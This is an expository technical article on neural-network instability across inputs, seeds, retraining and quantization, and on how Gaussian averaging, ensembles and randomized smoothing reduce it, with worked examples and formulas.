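# Gaussian averaging and Bayesian model averaging as remedies for unstable neural networks

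## What is unstable in a trained network, and how to measure it

A neural network is a function f(x, w) with many adjustable constants, called weights. The input x might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and w is the list of all the weights, which number in the thousands for a small network and in the billions for a large language model. When the task is to sort inputs into classes, the function returns one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the predicted label. Training adjusts w in many small steps until the predicted labels match the correct ones on a set of training examples about as well as they can.

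Networks trained this way can be very accurate and still unstable. A small change to the input, a second training run or a slight rounding of the weights can change the label, or keep the label but change the reasons an explanation method gives for it. Two families of remedy replace the single network with an average. Gaussian averaging averages a network's outputs or explanations over random normal noise in the inputs or the weights. Bayesian model averaging, like the closely related deep ensemble, averages over many different networks for the same task. How much either remedy helps depends on what is unstable.

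### Seeds, input gradients and attribution maps

Training is partly random. The weights start at random values, the examples arrive in shuffled order, and many recipes include dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step. A computer generates these choices from one starting number, the random seed. Training with the same seed should end at the same w, although some graphics-card libraries vary slightly from run to run regardless of the seed. Training with a different seed ends at a different w, usually with about the same accuracy.

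The simplest way to explain a single prediction is with the input gradient, the derivative of the winning class's score with respect to each input feature. For example, the score S = 3x₁ − x₂ has input gradient (3, −1), so a small increase in x₁ raises the score by three times that increase, while a small increase in x₂ lowers it one for one. Taking absolute values and dividing by their sum gives the two features scores of 0.75 and 0.25. These scores form an attribution map, which should express how much each input feature mattered to one prediction. For a photograph, it is a heat map over the pixels. There are more elaborate maps, such as integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight path from a blank reference image to the real one.

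The toy score is linear, so its gradient is the same at every x. A real network's gradient varies with x, and nothing in ordinary training prevents it from varying rapidly. It has also been proved that networks can assign the same labels yet have unrelated gradients.

### When the input changes

Researchers have known since 2013 that a deliberate change to an image, too small for a person to notice, can make a network mislabel it. The changed image is called an adversarial input. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) attacked the explanation of the prediction instead of the label. They searched for a perturbation δ that makes the attribution map of x + δ as different as possible from that of x, without changing any pixel by more than ε or changing the predicted label. The search takes 300 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the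 difference between the maps, then keeps the most different map among the images whose label did not change.

They ran this on 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, with three attribution methods. Even random changes altered the maps substantially. When every pixel was randomly shifted up or down by 8 brightness levels, the maps before and after shared, on average, less than 30% of their 1,000 most important pixels for all three methods. Deliberate attacks of the same size changed the maps far more. In one example, the map for a correctly labelled trailer truck moved to the cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

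The 30% figure suggests a larger change than is visible in the maps. Ghorbani and colleagues note in an appendix that random noise changed local pockets of the maps but did not substantially change their overall shape. Counting the top 1,000 pixels is a strict test, because many neighbouring pixels have nearly equal scores and easily swap ranks. The attacks, by contrast, produce clearly visible changes.

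They explain the instability through the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the score. When the input changes by δ, the gradient changes by approximately Hδ. A linear score has a Hessian of zero, so the map cannot change. A network's Hessian is not zero, and in an image with many thousands of pixels, tiny changes to each pixel can line up with H and add up to a large change in the gradient. Consistent with this, the smaller images of CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes) were harder to attack than ImageNet's.

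Ghorbani and colleagues think the network is fragile, not the attribution method, because the input gradients at x and x + δ are both correct. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) bases a new metric on the same distinction and argues that existing tests count weaknesses of the trained model against the attribution method, and vice versa. If the network's gradient does change sharply near x, a smoothed explanation is no longer a map of the gradient at x.

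### When the network is trained again

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer image network 100 times on CIFAR-10 for each source of randomness, varying that source and holding the others fixed. Accuracy was about 90%, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 percentage points, but two networks from the same set of 100 gave different labels to 10.7% of the test images on average. Two networks that are each wrong on 10% of the images can differ on at most 20% of them, so this is more than half of the possible maximum. Varying the initial weights, data order, random cropping of the images or graphics-card library produced almost the same disagreement, between 10.5% and 10.7%.

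Changing the training data also changes predicted labels. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, retrained small networks on nine chemistry benchmarks, each time on a random sample drawn with replacement from the same training set. Accuracy differed by 1.3 to 4.2 points between two retrainings, and 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules changed class. Resampling is a fairly large change, since two such samples share only about 40% of the examples. It is a reasonable approximation of a laboratory retraining on new measurements, but less so of adding a few records to an existing training set.

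Explanations are also unstable, even when the predicted class does not change. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compared the attribution maps of equally good networks only on inputs to which both gave the same class. On tabular data, networks with different initial weights generally shared fewer top features than networks that differed only in data order or dropout. The sources of randomness differed less on images. Initial weights often affected predictions more than the other sources did, too, whereas Summers and Dinneen found the sources nearly equal. The two groups trained different networks and measured disagreement differently, so a ranking of the sources on one task probably should not be assumed to hold on another.

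*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared how 435 pairs of features ranked across random initialisations, and 87% of the pairs reversed their order more than 10% of the time. The attribution method relies on random sampling, which adds its own noise, but a control experiment with one fixed network found that the variation between networks was about eight times that noise. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) retrained networks that plan delivery routes from four seeds, and gradient attributions agreed on only about half of the three most important stops. Coarser explanations, which identified only the broader family of features that dominated a decision, were much more stable, with agreement from about 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the model.

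### One weight at the start of training

Summers and Dinneen also looked for the smallest change that would have this effect. They altered a single initial weight by one bit, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three passes through the data, the altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by more than 10 percentage points. By the end of training the accuracies were close again, but across 100 such runs the networks differed on 10.6% of the predicted labels, about as much as networks whose initial weights were all different. The same one-bit change to a linear model altered none of its test predictions, but adding one hidden layer was enough to bring the instability back.

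Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, turned this into a controlled experiment. Train a network up to some step t. Copy it, and add a small perturbation to the weights of one copy. Then train both copies to the end with identical data order, identical image augmentation and deterministic arithmetic, so that the perturbation is the only difference between them. The perturbation was either Gaussian noise or the gradient from one extra batch of data, and they expressed its size relative to the scale of the initial weights. They compared the finished pair in four ways:

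- The distance between the two weight vectors (the ordinary Euclidean, or L2, distance).
- The loss barrier. Move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other, and record how far the training loss rises above a straight line between the losses at the two ends. A barrier of zero suggests that both networks lie in the same valley.
- The loss barrier after reordering neurons. Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, so an algorithm first permutes one network to match the other as closely as it can.
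- The similarity of the last hidden layer's outputs on the same inputs, expressed as an angle (Angular CKA). Zero means the same representation, a right angle means unrelated ones.

For a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, a perturbation of 0.01% of the initial scale at the very start of training produced a large barrier. So did a change to a single weight, which was well below the noise that the hardware introduces. Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers, which suggests that the pairs of networks had learned different functions, although a better matching algorithm might still find an ordering that lowers them.

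The same perturbations caused much lower barriers when applied only 0.5% of the way through training, about 125 steps into a run of 25,000. Past the halfway point, only perturbations of 10% of the initial scale left any barrier. A wider, shallower network with a slower learning-rate warmup was more stable, but no tested setting removed the instability at initialisation.

Networks that start from pre-trained weights are usually orders of magnitude more stable. But when Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on two of their text tasks, the most heavily pre-trained checkpoint showed the largest barriers. Distance between weights is a poor guide to whether two networks behave alike. When an image network moved from one CIFAR task to another, the barrier was 0.00 even though the two weight vectors ended about 39 units apart.

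None of the four measures counts changed labels, so the fading does not show that labels become stable. Summers and Dinneen kept training runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes, then turned on ordinary randomness, and still got nearly the full spread in final accuracy. Their randomness continued to the end of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues applied a single perturbation. A network past its chaotic phase is no longer at risk of landing in a distant valley, but its borderline labels can still change, because two networks in the same valley can differ on individual examples.

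### When the finished weights change

The weights of a trained network also change in routine use, most often through quantization, which saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that, across many language models, most quantization schemes kept accuracy within 1% of the original but changed a sizeable share of the answers, more on hard tests than on easy ones.

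Recent measurements show that quantization can change a model's answers while barely changing its accuracy. In *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), an 8-bit copy of a language model with 0.6 billion weights scored 49.5% against the original's 49.6%, but 5.0% of its answers were different. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports that a 4-bit copy of a 27-billion-weight model changed 1,000 decisions, or 3.2%, with no measurable loss of accuracy, because it gained about as many right answers as it lost. Running the unrounded model on different software changed about 155 decisions, so quantization does not account for all of the changes.

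Changing a network's weights can also alter its explanations much more than its predictions. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) deliberately fine-tuned image networks to give misleading attribution maps, which lowered accuracy by only 1% to 2%.

### Five measures of stability

The rate of changed labels, also called churn, flips or disagreement, is the share of test inputs to which two networks give different labels. Suppose there are 100 test inputs, network A is wrong on numbers 1 to 10, and network B is wrong on numbers 6 to 15. Both are 90% accurate. If they give the same wrong labels on numbers 6 to 10, they differ only on the ten inputs that one of them gets wrong and the other gets right, so the rate is 10%. Apicella and colleagues use a stricter count, ambiguity, which is the share of inputs on which at least two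 networks in a pool differ. If we add a network C that is wrong on numbers 16 to 25, the average rate over pairs is about 17%, while the ambiguity is 25%. Adding networks can raise ambiguity but never lower it, so it is not comparable with a pairwise rate.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly after an adversarial attack of a stated size. If the network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, and an attack that may change each pixel by up to 8 levels makes it misclassify 55 of those, its robust accuracy at that size is 35%. A weak attack fails to find some adversarial inputs, so it overestimates robust accuracy.

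Cosine similarity compares the directions of two gradients. To compute it, we multiply the gradients entry by entry, add up the products, and divide the sum by the product of the two lengths. The result is 24/25 = 0.96 for (3, 4) and (4, 3), 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3), and −1 for gradients in opposite directions. It does not depend on length, so it is 1 for (3, 4) and (30, 40) even though the second gradient is ten times as long.

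Top-k overlap is the number of features that two maps share among their k highest-scoring, divided by k. It ignores the rest of the ranking. For the maps (0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05) and (0.35, 0.10, 0.30, 0.20, 0.05), the top two features are 1 and 2 in the first and 1 and 3 in the second, so the overlap is 1/2. For k = 3 it is 2/3. Two unrelated maps share a quarter of their top 25% on average, so an overlap of 0.3 at that setting is barely above chance, while 0.3 for the top 1% would be far above it. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) reports overlap, cosine similarity and a correlation over the full ranking. This is sensible, since two maps can score well on one measure and badly on another.

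Maximum sensitivity measures how far an attribution map can move when the input moves a little. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) required similar inputs to get similar explanations, and bounded the ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input. For the gradients of common networks, that ratio can be infinite because the gradient jumps. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) therefore measured the change in the explanation without dividing by the change in the input. If Φ(x) is the map at x, maximum sensitivity is the largest value of ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all inputs y within a distance r of x.

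Suppose the map at x is (0.6, 0.4), and three nearby inputs give (0.5, 0.5), (0.6, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.0). Their distances from the map at x are 0.14, 0.10 and 0.50, so the estimate is the largest, 0.50. In practice people draw the neighbours at random, so the true maximum is at least as large as the estimate. Yeh and colleagues measured 0.86 for the input gradient on handwritten digits and 0.77 for integrated gradients. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports 1.448 and about 1.2 for the same two methods. The input gradient scores higher in both papers, but the absolute values depend on r, on the data and on the scaling of the maps, so only comparisons within one experiment mean much.

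Yeh and colleagues point out that if a map is the same for every input, it gets a perfect maximum sensitivity score of zero but explains nothing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists maximum sensitivity among the standard measures and pairs it with a check on whether the map predicts how the output changes. A smoothed map also needs a fidelity score that measures how close it stays to the same network's unsmoothed map.

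### What the two kinds of average replace

Gaussian averaging keeps one network and replaces its value at a point with its mean value nearby. Instead of f(x, w), it returns the mean of f(x + ε, w) or of f(x, w + ε) over many draws of normal noise ε, whose standard deviation, sigma, is the noise level. The same method works for attribution maps, which are computed for each draw of ε and then averaged.

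Bayesian model averaging replaces the single trained network's output with the mean of f(x, w₁), …, f(x, w_M), where w₁, …, w_M are many weight settings drawn from the posterior. The posterior is the probability distribution over weights obtained by combining a prior with the training data. A deep ensemble also averages M outputs, but gets its weight settings by training M times from different seeds.

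## What an average can remove and what it leaves

Averaging a single network's output over neighbouring inputs can cancel small fluctuations, and averaging over networks from different training runs can cancel errors that vary randomly from run to run. Neither average reduces an error that all its samples share.

### Noise as a filter

A network with one input x and output f(x) = x + a sin(kx) computes a straight line with a ripple of height a and frequency k, so each full wave is 2π/k wide. With a = 0.01 and k = 1000, the prediction is stable because the ripple never moves the output by more than 0.01. But an explanation based on the gradient is unstable, because the gradient, 1 + ak cos(kx), swings between −9 and 11, and shifting x by half a wave, about 0.003, can take it from one extreme to the other.

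Now add normal noise ε with standard deviation σ to the input, and average. The straight line averages to itself, because the noise has mean zero. The ripple becomes sin(kx + kε) = sin(kx) cos(kε) + cos(kx) sin(kε). The mean of sin(kε) is zero, since positive and negative noise are equally likely, and the mean of cos(kε) is exp(−k²σ²/2), a standard property of the normal distribution. So the averaged function is

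x + a exp(−k²σ²/2) sin(kx),

and the ripple in its gradient has height ak exp(−k²σ²/2). With σ = 0.005 the exponent is −12.5, and the ripple falls from 10 to about 0.00004. Most of the fall happens over a narrow range of noise levels:

| Noise level σ | Height of the gradient's ripple | Gradient at its lowest point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −9 |
| 0.001 | 6.1 | −5.1 |
| 0.002 | 1.4 | −0.35 |
| 0.003 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
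| 0.005 | 0.00004 | 1.00 |

Ghorbani and colleagues traced fragile attribution maps to large second derivatives. Here averaging lowers the largest second derivative from 10,000 to 0.04, so a small step in x can no longer change the gradient much.

The same calculation applies to nearly any function, because nearly any function is a sum of waves. Averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies a wave of frequency k by exp(−k²σ²/2), and differentiation multiplies it by k. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) therefore describes the gradient as a high-pass filter, which amplifies fast waves, and the noise as a low-pass filter, which suppresses them. Together they let through a band of frequencies. For plain gradients the combined factor is k exp(−k²σ²/2), which peaks at k = 1/σ, so the band is centred near k = 200 when σ = 0.005 and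 near k = 1000 when σ = 0.001.

Maps of the same prediction at two noise levels can therefore contradict each other. In the last column of the table, the sign flips between σ = 0.002 and σ = 0.003, so a user at the lower setting would conclude that raising the input lowers the output, while a user at the higher setting would conclude the opposite. Both gradients are correct, because each noise level defines a different smoothed function.

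Real networks have a lot of fast variation to filter. Most use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so the gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) argues that high frequencies dominate the plain gradients of such networks. "High frequency" here means that the score oscillates rapidly as the pixel values change, not that the picture has fine detail. Sharp fluctuations of this kind originally motivated *SmoothGrad* (2017), which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

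The factor exp(−k²σ²/2) depends only on the frequency k and the noise level σ, so averaging removes a real ripple as thoroughly as a spurious one. If the correct answer is x + 0.01 sin(1000x), averaging at σ = 0.005 erases the sine term. Averaging also flattens single narrow features. Suppose a machine vibrates dangerously only at speeds within about 0.001 of a certain value, and a network has correctly learned to output a bell-shaped peak there, with height 1 and standard deviation s = 0.001. Averaging at σ = 0.005 lowers the peak to s/√(s² + σ²) ≈ 0.20, so an alarm with a threshold of 0.5 would never go off. A good σ has to be larger than the scale of the unwanted ripples and smaller than the scale of the features that matter, which is impossible if those scales overlap.

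The formula also assumes infinitely many draws of noise. At σ = 0.005, the individual gradients scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of about 7, so the mean of 50 draws is typically off by about 1, which is as large as the slope itself. Reducing the typical error to 0.1 takes about 5,000 draws.

Averaging also limits how steep the function can be, however jagged the original was. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) uses the fact that the gradient of the averaged function equals the mean of ε f(x + ε)/σ², which does not involve the derivative of f. If f always lies between 0 and 1, the averaged output therefore cannot change faster than about 0.4/σ in any direction. An attacker who moves the input by σ/4 can shift the averaged output by at most 0.1.

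Averaging over noise in the weights works on the same principle, but the damping depends on a different variable. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) treats three explanation methods as the same smoothing operation: SmoothGrad applies it to the inputs, NoiseGrad to the weights and FusionGrad to both. For a network f = sin(wx), noise in the weight w gives an average of exp(−x²σ²/2) sin(wx), so the damping depends on the size of the input x and not on w. A noise level that suits the inputs is therefore little guide to the right level for the weights.

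### Many networks and their shared error

Noise draws are independent of one another, so the sampling error shrinks as fast as it can. Networks usually have something in common. Suppose n networks each give an output with variance v, and any two of the outputs have correlation c. The variance of their sum contains n variances of size v and n(n − 1) covariances of size cv. Dividing by n² gives

variance of the mean = v/n + (1 − 1/n)cv.

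The first term vanishes as n grows, and the second approaches cv. With v = 1 and c = 0.3, the variance is 0.37 for ten networks and 0.31 for a hundred, and it never falls below 0.30. *DICE* (2021) applies the formula to deep ensembles and notes that the variance falls by the full factor n only if the errors are uncorrelated. Its version uses the average variance and average covariance over all members, so the networks need not be equally variable or equally correlated.

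The value of c depends on what changes from one repetition to the next, so it is easy to misread. Each network's output can be written as the correct value plus b plus eᵢ, where b is an error common to every network with this architecture and training set, and eᵢ is the error specific to one seed. The mean output of n networks is then the correct value plus b plus the mean of the eᵢ.

Two ensembles trained on the same data from different seeds have the same b. They differ only through their eᵢ, and this difference shrinks to zero as n grows. If they are trained on different data, they also differ in b, and averaging over more seeds does not reduce that difference. If b has variance 0.3 and each eᵢ has variance 0.7, the correlation is 0.3, as in the example above. The difference between two ten-network ensembles then has a variance of 0.14 when they share their training data and 0.74 when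 they don't.

A large ensemble can be extremely stable and still wrong, because its error converges to b. Samples from a posterior have the same limitation, since they share a prior, an architecture and a training set. If two large ensembles trained on the same data agree, that is evidence that the random seeds no longer affect the answer, but only weak evidence that the answer is correct.

These formulas apply to scores. Only approximate versions exist for hard labels, as *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (2023) points out, and the benefit of averaging depends heavily on how close an input is to the boundary between classes. Suppose an input's score is normally distributed across seeds, with a mean 0.1 above the boundary and a standard deviation of 0.3. Two single networks then give different labels 47% of the time, two ten-network ensembles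 25%, and two hundred-network ensembles about 0.1%. If the mean is only 0.01 above the boundary, two hundred-network ensembles disagree 47% of the time. An input ten times closer to the boundary needs a hundred times as many networks for the same level of agreement, so some labels will still vary between ensembles of any practical size.

For attribution maps, the direction of the gradient usually matters more than its length. Scale each network's gradient to length 1, and let ρ be the mean cosine similarity between the gradients of two networks. Then take two separate groups of n networks and average the gradients within each group. The dot product of the two averages is a mean over n² pairs of networks, so its expected value is ρ. The squared length of one average is a mean over n pairs of a gradient with itself, each contributing 1, and n(n − 1) pairs of different gradients, each contributing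 ρ on average. That makes (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Dividing the dot product by the squared length gives

cosine between the two averages ≈ nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Psychologists have used the same formula since 1910 to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when it has more questions. When ρ = 0.1, single networks barely agree, but the cosine between averages of ten networks is 0.53, and between averages of a hundred it is 0.92. When ρ = 0.01, averages of a hundred networks reach only 0.50. Reaching 0.9 takes 81 networks per average when ρ = 0.1 and 21 when ρ = 0.3.

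The result depends on several assumptions. Every gradient must have the same length, since otherwise the networks with steep outputs dominate the average. Networks in different groups must be as similar as networks in the same group, which holds if all of them come from one training recipe with independent seeds, but fails if the second group trains on different data. The formula also divides one expected value by another, which is accurate only when the dot product and the lengths stay close to their expected values. Finally, ρ must be positive, because if it is zero, the gradients have no common direction to recover and the expected agreement is zero for any n. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) nevertheless measured rising agreement between gradient maps as ensembles grew to 20 members.

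Averages can agree closely with each other and still be poor maps of any one network. As n grows, the cosine between the average and the gradient of a single network approaches √ρ, which is only 0.32 for ρ = 0.1. The hundred-network map is highly reproducible, but it explains the hundred-network ensemble rather than any one network deployed alone.

### When the average of the explanations explains the average

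There are two ways to get a map for an ensemble. One is to treat the ensemble as a single large function and explain that. The other is to explain each network separately and average the maps. Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove a condition under which the results are identical. They represent an explanation method as an operator T that turns a function into a map. If T is linear, and does not depend on the weights W except through the function f_W, then

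T[mean of f_W] = mean of T[f_W].

An explanation method is linear if the map of a sum of functions is the sum of their maps, and scaling a function scales its map by the same factor. The lemma follows because a mean is a scaled sum. The paper's theorem then states that the equality holds at almost every input for the input gradient, integrated gradients and, in ReLU networks, LRP-0. LRP-0 is the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer. In the paper's analysis, it is equivalent to multiplying the input by the gradient.

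The theorem holds for "almost every" input because a ReLU network has kinks, where its gradient does not exist. A fixed network has kinks on only a negligible set of inputs. Bykov and colleagues swap the order of integration over inputs and weights to show that the set of inputs where a non-negligible share of the posterior's networks have a kink is also negligible.

This saves memory, because the maps can be computed one network at a time, whereas differentiating the whole ensemble at once requires holding every network and its intermediate calculations in memory. By the same reasoning, the mean of the gradients under Gaussian noise is the gradient of the mean output, provided that the output has no jumps.

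Taking absolute values before averaging breaks the equality between the mean of the gradients and the gradient of the mean. If one network computes 3x₁ − x₂ and another computes −3x₁ − x₂, their mean is −x₂, which ignores x₁. The gradients (3, −1) and (−3, −1) average to (0, −1), which is the correct map. If we take absolute values first, both maps become (3, 1), and so does their average, which ranks x₁ as three times as important as x₂. The safe order is to average the signed maps and then take absolute values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes the same point about noise, that the mean of absolute gradients is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

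In the earlier ripple example, x + 0.01 sin(1000x), the mean gradient at σ = 0.005 is 1, but the mean absolute gradient is 6.4 and the mean squared gradient is 51. Mehrpanah and colleagues prefer squared gradients, partly because squares cannot cancel. Their formula implies that fast waves fade from the squared map as σ grows, but that doesn't happen here. The squared map becomes smooth, but it settles at a value that comes almost entirely from the ripple.

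Other common steps cause the same problem. Grad-CAM, which builds a heat map from a late layer of an image network, ends by replacing negative values with zero, so it is not linear, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists it as linear. Dividing each map by its own total is not linear either. The maps must also explain the quantity that the ensemble averages, so an ensemble that averages probabilities needs gradients of probabilities. With two classes, that gradient is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the raw score, so a network at p = 0.5 gets about 25 times the weight of a network at p = 0.99. Averaging raw-score gradients would weight the two networks equally and explain an ensemble that averages raw scores instead.

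Majority votes break the equality more completely. Suppose three networks give class A probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10. The vote goes to A, two to one, while the mean probability is 0.37, which favours B. Each vote is also a step function of the input, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and so is the average of these gradients. Under Gaussian noise, the share of votes for A still changes smoothly with the input, because the jump falls at a different place for each draw. The true gradient of this share can be large, and averaging the gradients of the votes misses all of it. This matters for randomized smoothing, which classifies by votes.

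Even when the equality holds exactly, the average map can be misleading. If half the networks rely only on feature 1 and the other half only on feature 2, the average map gives both features equal credit, although no network relies on both. Bykov and colleagues warn that plain averaging can hide meaningful variation of this kind.

### Averaging outputs and averaging weights

Averaging the outputs of n networks requires running all n. Averaging their weights and running one network takes less compute, but the result is generally a different function from the average of the outputs, and sometimes a useless one.

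A network with two hidden ReLU units can output x for every input x. The first unit computes ReLU(x), the second computes ReLU(−x), and the output is the first minus the second. Its weights are (1, −1, 1, −1), with the two into the hidden units listed before the two out of them. Swapping the hidden units, together with their outgoing weights, changes the weights to (−1, 1, −1, 1) but leaves the output unchanged. Averaging the two networks' outputs therefore gives x, but averaging their weights gives (0, 0, 0, 0), a network that outputs zero for every input.

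This goes wrong along the straight line between the two networks. At a fraction t of the way across, the output is (1 − 2t)²x, so it falls from x to zero at the midpoint and then returns to x. This is the loss barrier that Kwok and colleagues measured, here between two networks that compute the same function but have weight vectors 4 units apart.

The units in a ten-unit hidden layer can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways without changing the network's function, and nothing makes separate training runs settle on the same order. If the prior treats all hidden units alike, every order is equally probable under the exact posterior, so the posterior mean of the weights is the same for every unit in the layer. The mean output is unaffected, since all the orders compute the same function.

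One can try reordering the units before averaging. In the toy example, swapping the second network's units back makes the two weight vectors equal, and the barrier disappears. For trained networks, *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) describes a search for the order that minimises the distance between the two weight vectors. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) used such methods to join large image networks without any barrier, in seconds to minutes, but failed to do so for narrow ones. That may be one reason reordering did not help in Kwok and colleagues' experiment. The theory covers much simpler cases. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that in two-layer linear networks with invertible weight matrices, the perfect solutions form two separate regions, and that reordering hidden units can move a network from one to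 the other.

Even when the units are matched, averaging the weights of two networks is not the same as averaging their outputs. Suppose a network has one hidden unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight v, so that it outputs vwx for positive x. If both weights are 1 in one network and 3 in another, the networks output x and 9x, with a mean of 5x, but a network with the averaged weights outputs 4x. If the weights are 1.9 and 2.1 instead, the mean output is 4.01x and the averaged weights give 4x, which is close enough for most purposes. Weight averaging is therefore reasonable for nearby points on one training run, as in stochastic weight averaging, but risky for networks trained from different seeds.

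The distinction also affects explanations. Bykov and colleagues use the map of the mean-weight network as a baseline, separate from the mean of the maps. They omit that baseline for their deep ensemble of 100 networks.

### Which average fits which instability

Noise and retraining affect different parts of a network's behaviour. Suppose training with one seed produces the function x plus a ripple, and training with another produces −x plus a ripple. Gaussian averaging removes both ripples but leaves gradients of 1 and −1, which point in opposite directions. This fits the finding of *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) that SmoothGrad did not significantly increase agreement between retrained models beyond what ensembling had achieved.

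Averaging over networks shrinks ripples slowly as the number of networks grows. If a hundred networks have gradient ripples of height 10 in random positions, their mean still has a ripple of about 1. If the ripples are all in the same position, averaging does not shrink them.

| What changes | Average that addresses it | What it leaves or loses |
|---|---|---|
| The input, by a small random amount | Gaussian averaging over inputs, with sigma above the scale of the ripples | Leaves sampling error; loses real features finer than sigma |
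| The input, by a deliberate attack | Gaussian averaging over inputs | Leaves attacks that are large compared with sigma |
| The finished weights, by rounding or a small edit | Gaussian averaging over weights | Leaves changes that are large compared with the weight noise, and the one network's own errors |
| The random seed | A deep ensemble or Bayesian model averaging, using outputs and not weights | Leaves errors common to all the networks, and labels very near a boundary |
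| The training data | Averaging over networks, but only in part | Leaves the shared error, which changes with the data |
| The attribution map, after retraining | The mean of signed gradients over many networks | Loses fidelity to any single network |

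## Averaging predictions over noisy inputs

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and returns the most frequent label. Averaging over the noise makes the vote shares change gradually as the input moves, so a label that wins by a wide margin also wins at every input within some distance. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derived the largest distance that the vote shares alone can guarantee. Two earlier groups had proved smaller distances.

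### From votes to a radius

Let f be the base classifier, an ordinary network that returns a label. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give to x + ε, where each entry of ε is independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability of that label and pB the probability of the runner-up. By the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, g gives the same label at x + δ for every change δ shorter than

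R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 with probability 0.9. Lengths are measured in the L2 norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The theorem assumes nothing about f, which can be a network of any size or an online service that returns only labels.

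Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so in practice it has to come from a sample:

1. Train the base classifier on images with Gaussian noise added, using the same σ as later.
2. For a new input, classify a small batch of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most frequent label as the candidate A.
3. Classify a much larger fresh batch, often 10,000 or 100,000 copies, and count the votes for A.
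4. From that count, compute a lower bound on pA that has at most a small probability α of being too high. The usual α is 0.001.
5. If the bound is above 1/2, return A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second batch has to be fresh because the label that led the first batch may have led partly by luck, which would inflate its share of that batch. If the network classifies 9,000 of 10,000 fresh copies as A, the lower bound on pA is about 0.89, and at σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.61.

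Step 5 simplifies the theorem by setting pB to its largest possible value, 1 − pA. This reduces the radius only slightly when two labels share nearly all the votes, but a lot when the votes are spread over many labels. If A has a probability of 0.45 and eleven other labels have 0.05 each, the theorem gives a radius of 0.38, but the procedure abstains because A has no majority.

Predicting a label without certifying a radius takes much less computation. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each ImageNet photograph, which took 0.15 seconds, and their classifier abstained whenever a statistical test could not separate the top two labels. It abstained on 12% of the images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

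### Why the radius holds

Suppose f labels 90% of the noisy copies around x as A, and an attacker moves the input to x + δ. The noisy copies now form a cloud around x + δ, and the share labelled A depends on which points in space f labels as A. We know only that those points make up 90% of the old cloud. The proof therefore uses the worst case, which is the labelling that gives A the smallest share of the new cloud while still giving it 90% of the old one.

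Statisticians solve the same problem when they design a test to tell two distributions apart, using the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933. In the worst case, points are labeled A starting where the new cloud is thinnest relative to the old one, until A has 90% of the old cloud. At a point z, the ratio of the new density to the old is exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/2σ²), which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst-case A region is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.64 from x.

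If the input moves a distance s straight towards this boundary, A's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − s/σ), which is 75% for s = 0.3 and 50% for s = 0.64. Any other classifier that labels 90% of the original cloud as A leaves A with at least this share after a move of the same length, so A keeps its majority under any change shorter than 0.64. With more than two labels, the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + s/σ), and the two shares are equal at s = R.

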